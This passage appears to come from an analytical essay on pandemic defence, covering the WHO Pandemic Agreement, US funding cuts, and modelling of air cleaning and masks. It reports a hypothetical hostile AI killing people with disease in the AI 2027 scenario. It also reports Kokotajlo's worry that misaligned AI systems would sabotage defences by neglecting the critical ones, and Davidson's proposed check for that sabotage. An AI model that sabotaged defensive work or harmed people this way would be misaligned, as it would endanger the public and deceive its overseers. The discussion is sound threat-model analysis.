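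International rules have advanced slowly since then. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under it, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This could help the least-covered places, where the shortages of 2021 were worst. But countries can sign the agreement only after the assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. It then takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The United States, home to much of the world's vaccine industry, announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the WHO, effective a year later.

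American funding has become less certain too. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million, or about 36 per cent, from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies, and $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products. Congress sets the final amounts. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna had designed in two days.

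### Amodei and Buterin on biological defence

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that expectations for biological defence should be limited. He writes that biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", whereas detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised very quickly across large numbers of people. In his view, much of the damage happens before the response takes effect unless that response is extremely fast, which it rarely is. He supports work on early detection, air purification, protective equipment and rapid vaccines. He thinks new technology could shift the balance towards defence, but until it does, he would rely mainly on prevention.

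Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach the same conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect cures for an engineered disease to lag behind the disease, and note that many viruses still have no cure.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a hostile AI uses disease to kill almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings by then.

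He describes three defences that would already be running when an outbreak began:

- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light clean the air, which he guesses would cut transmission to a quarter.
- Automatic testing tells people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, which would cut it to a third.
- A general strengthening of the immune system in the nose and lungs would cut it to two thirds.

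Multiplying the effects of these defences gives an 18-fold reduction in R, within Buterin's range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. That may be slightly too strong, because King and colleagues give a vaccination threshold of 95 per cent for measles, which implies an R of 20, and an 18-fold reduction would leave R at 1.1, still above 1. The same defences would reduce an R of 3 to 0.17, so they could stop such a disease even if they worked much less well than he hopes.

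Buterin thinks a war against such an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that a good chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. He also sets three conditions: local authorities that the AI doesn't control must manage physical security; the AI must not be able to hack all the defences at once; and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

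Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that careful preparation by a friendly and roughly equal AI could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one. But he doubts that such an AI would be there to prepare, because he expects power to be too concentrated by then. He thinks well-behaved systems six months behind the leader would probably lose. If all the most capable systems were hostile, they could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Abram Demski similarly notes in the same discussion that all the defensive technology in the AI 2027 scenario would come from AI systems that were working together.

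Tom Davidson, another participant, is less pessimistic. He thinks a six-month lag might not matter much, because physical construction takes years even with AI. To check for sabotage, he suggests that human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and compare it with the AI's. If the AI's list leaves out a good idea that the experts found, that is some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that people would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary difference in priorities, and that those who suspected it would not persuade enough of the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build the defences in time, since even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast preventive measures.

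### Air cleaning and stockpiled masks

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different defences in mind. Amodei's objection applies to mobilised defence. Air filters are a standing defence, so they work even against an outbreak nobody has noticed, but people have to install them beforehand in enough places to make a difference.

Suppose clean air cuts transmission to a quarter of its usual level, as Buterin guesses, but only in the places that have it. If those places account for a share s of all transmission, R falls to R × (1 − 0.75s). The table starts from an R of 3 and assumes five days between one infection and the next. Its last column uses the earlier capacity formula for an outbreak that begins with one new case a day.

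| Share of transmission in places with clean air | R | Doubling time | How long a capacity of 1,000 new cases a day keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.2 days | 31 days |
| Half | 1.88 | 5.5 days | 55 days |
| Three quarters | 1.31 | 12.7 days | 127 days |
| All | 0.75 | Outbreak shrinks | No limit |

Clean air would have to cover 89 per cent of transmission to stop this disease by itself, which looks very hard when so much infection happens at home. Partial coverage still helps by making mobilised defenders more effective. With half of transmission covered, tracers have to prevent 47 per cent of the remaining transmission instead of 67 per cent, and they have more than three extra weeks before cases exceed their capacity.

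Buterin's three defences would together reduce R by a factor of 18 only if they covered all transmission. If each covered a random half, they would reduce R by a factor of 2.9, from 3 to 1.04. If all three covered the same half, R would fall only to 1.58. Extra effort therefore does more good in buildings and countries that have no protection than in those that already have some.

Stockpiled masks are partly a standing defence and partly a mobilised one, because they are made before launch but still have to be distributed and put on afterwards. Masks in a workplace cupboard can be in use within an hour of a warning, while masks in a national warehouse may take weeks to arrive. Reusable masks make large stockpiles more practical. Over 90 days, ten million essential workers would need 1.8 billion disposable masks at two a day each, or ten million reusable masks with spare filters.

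Companies may hesitate to stockpile supplies such as masks if they expect a government to seize them in an emergency. Amodei mentions a remedy called a resilience market, in which the government promises in advance to pay an agreed price. This would reward suppliers for storing masks before anyone needs them and would cost the government little in years without a pandemic.

Kokotajlo's question about who would build the defences is most serious for inventions that don't exist yet, such as Buterin's wearable device that prints and injects medicines. People can already use filters, ventilation and masks, without needing help from an advanced AI or having to trust one. But these protect only against airborne diseases, and a hostile AI with time to plan might choose a different kind of attack.

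More crews can also install air cleaning sooner. If a country each year fitted it in additional places that account for 5 per cent of transmission, it would need 15 years to cover three quarters of transmission. With twice as many crews and enough equipment, it would need seven and a half, and if the crews began with the most crowded rooms, much of the benefit would come in the first few years.
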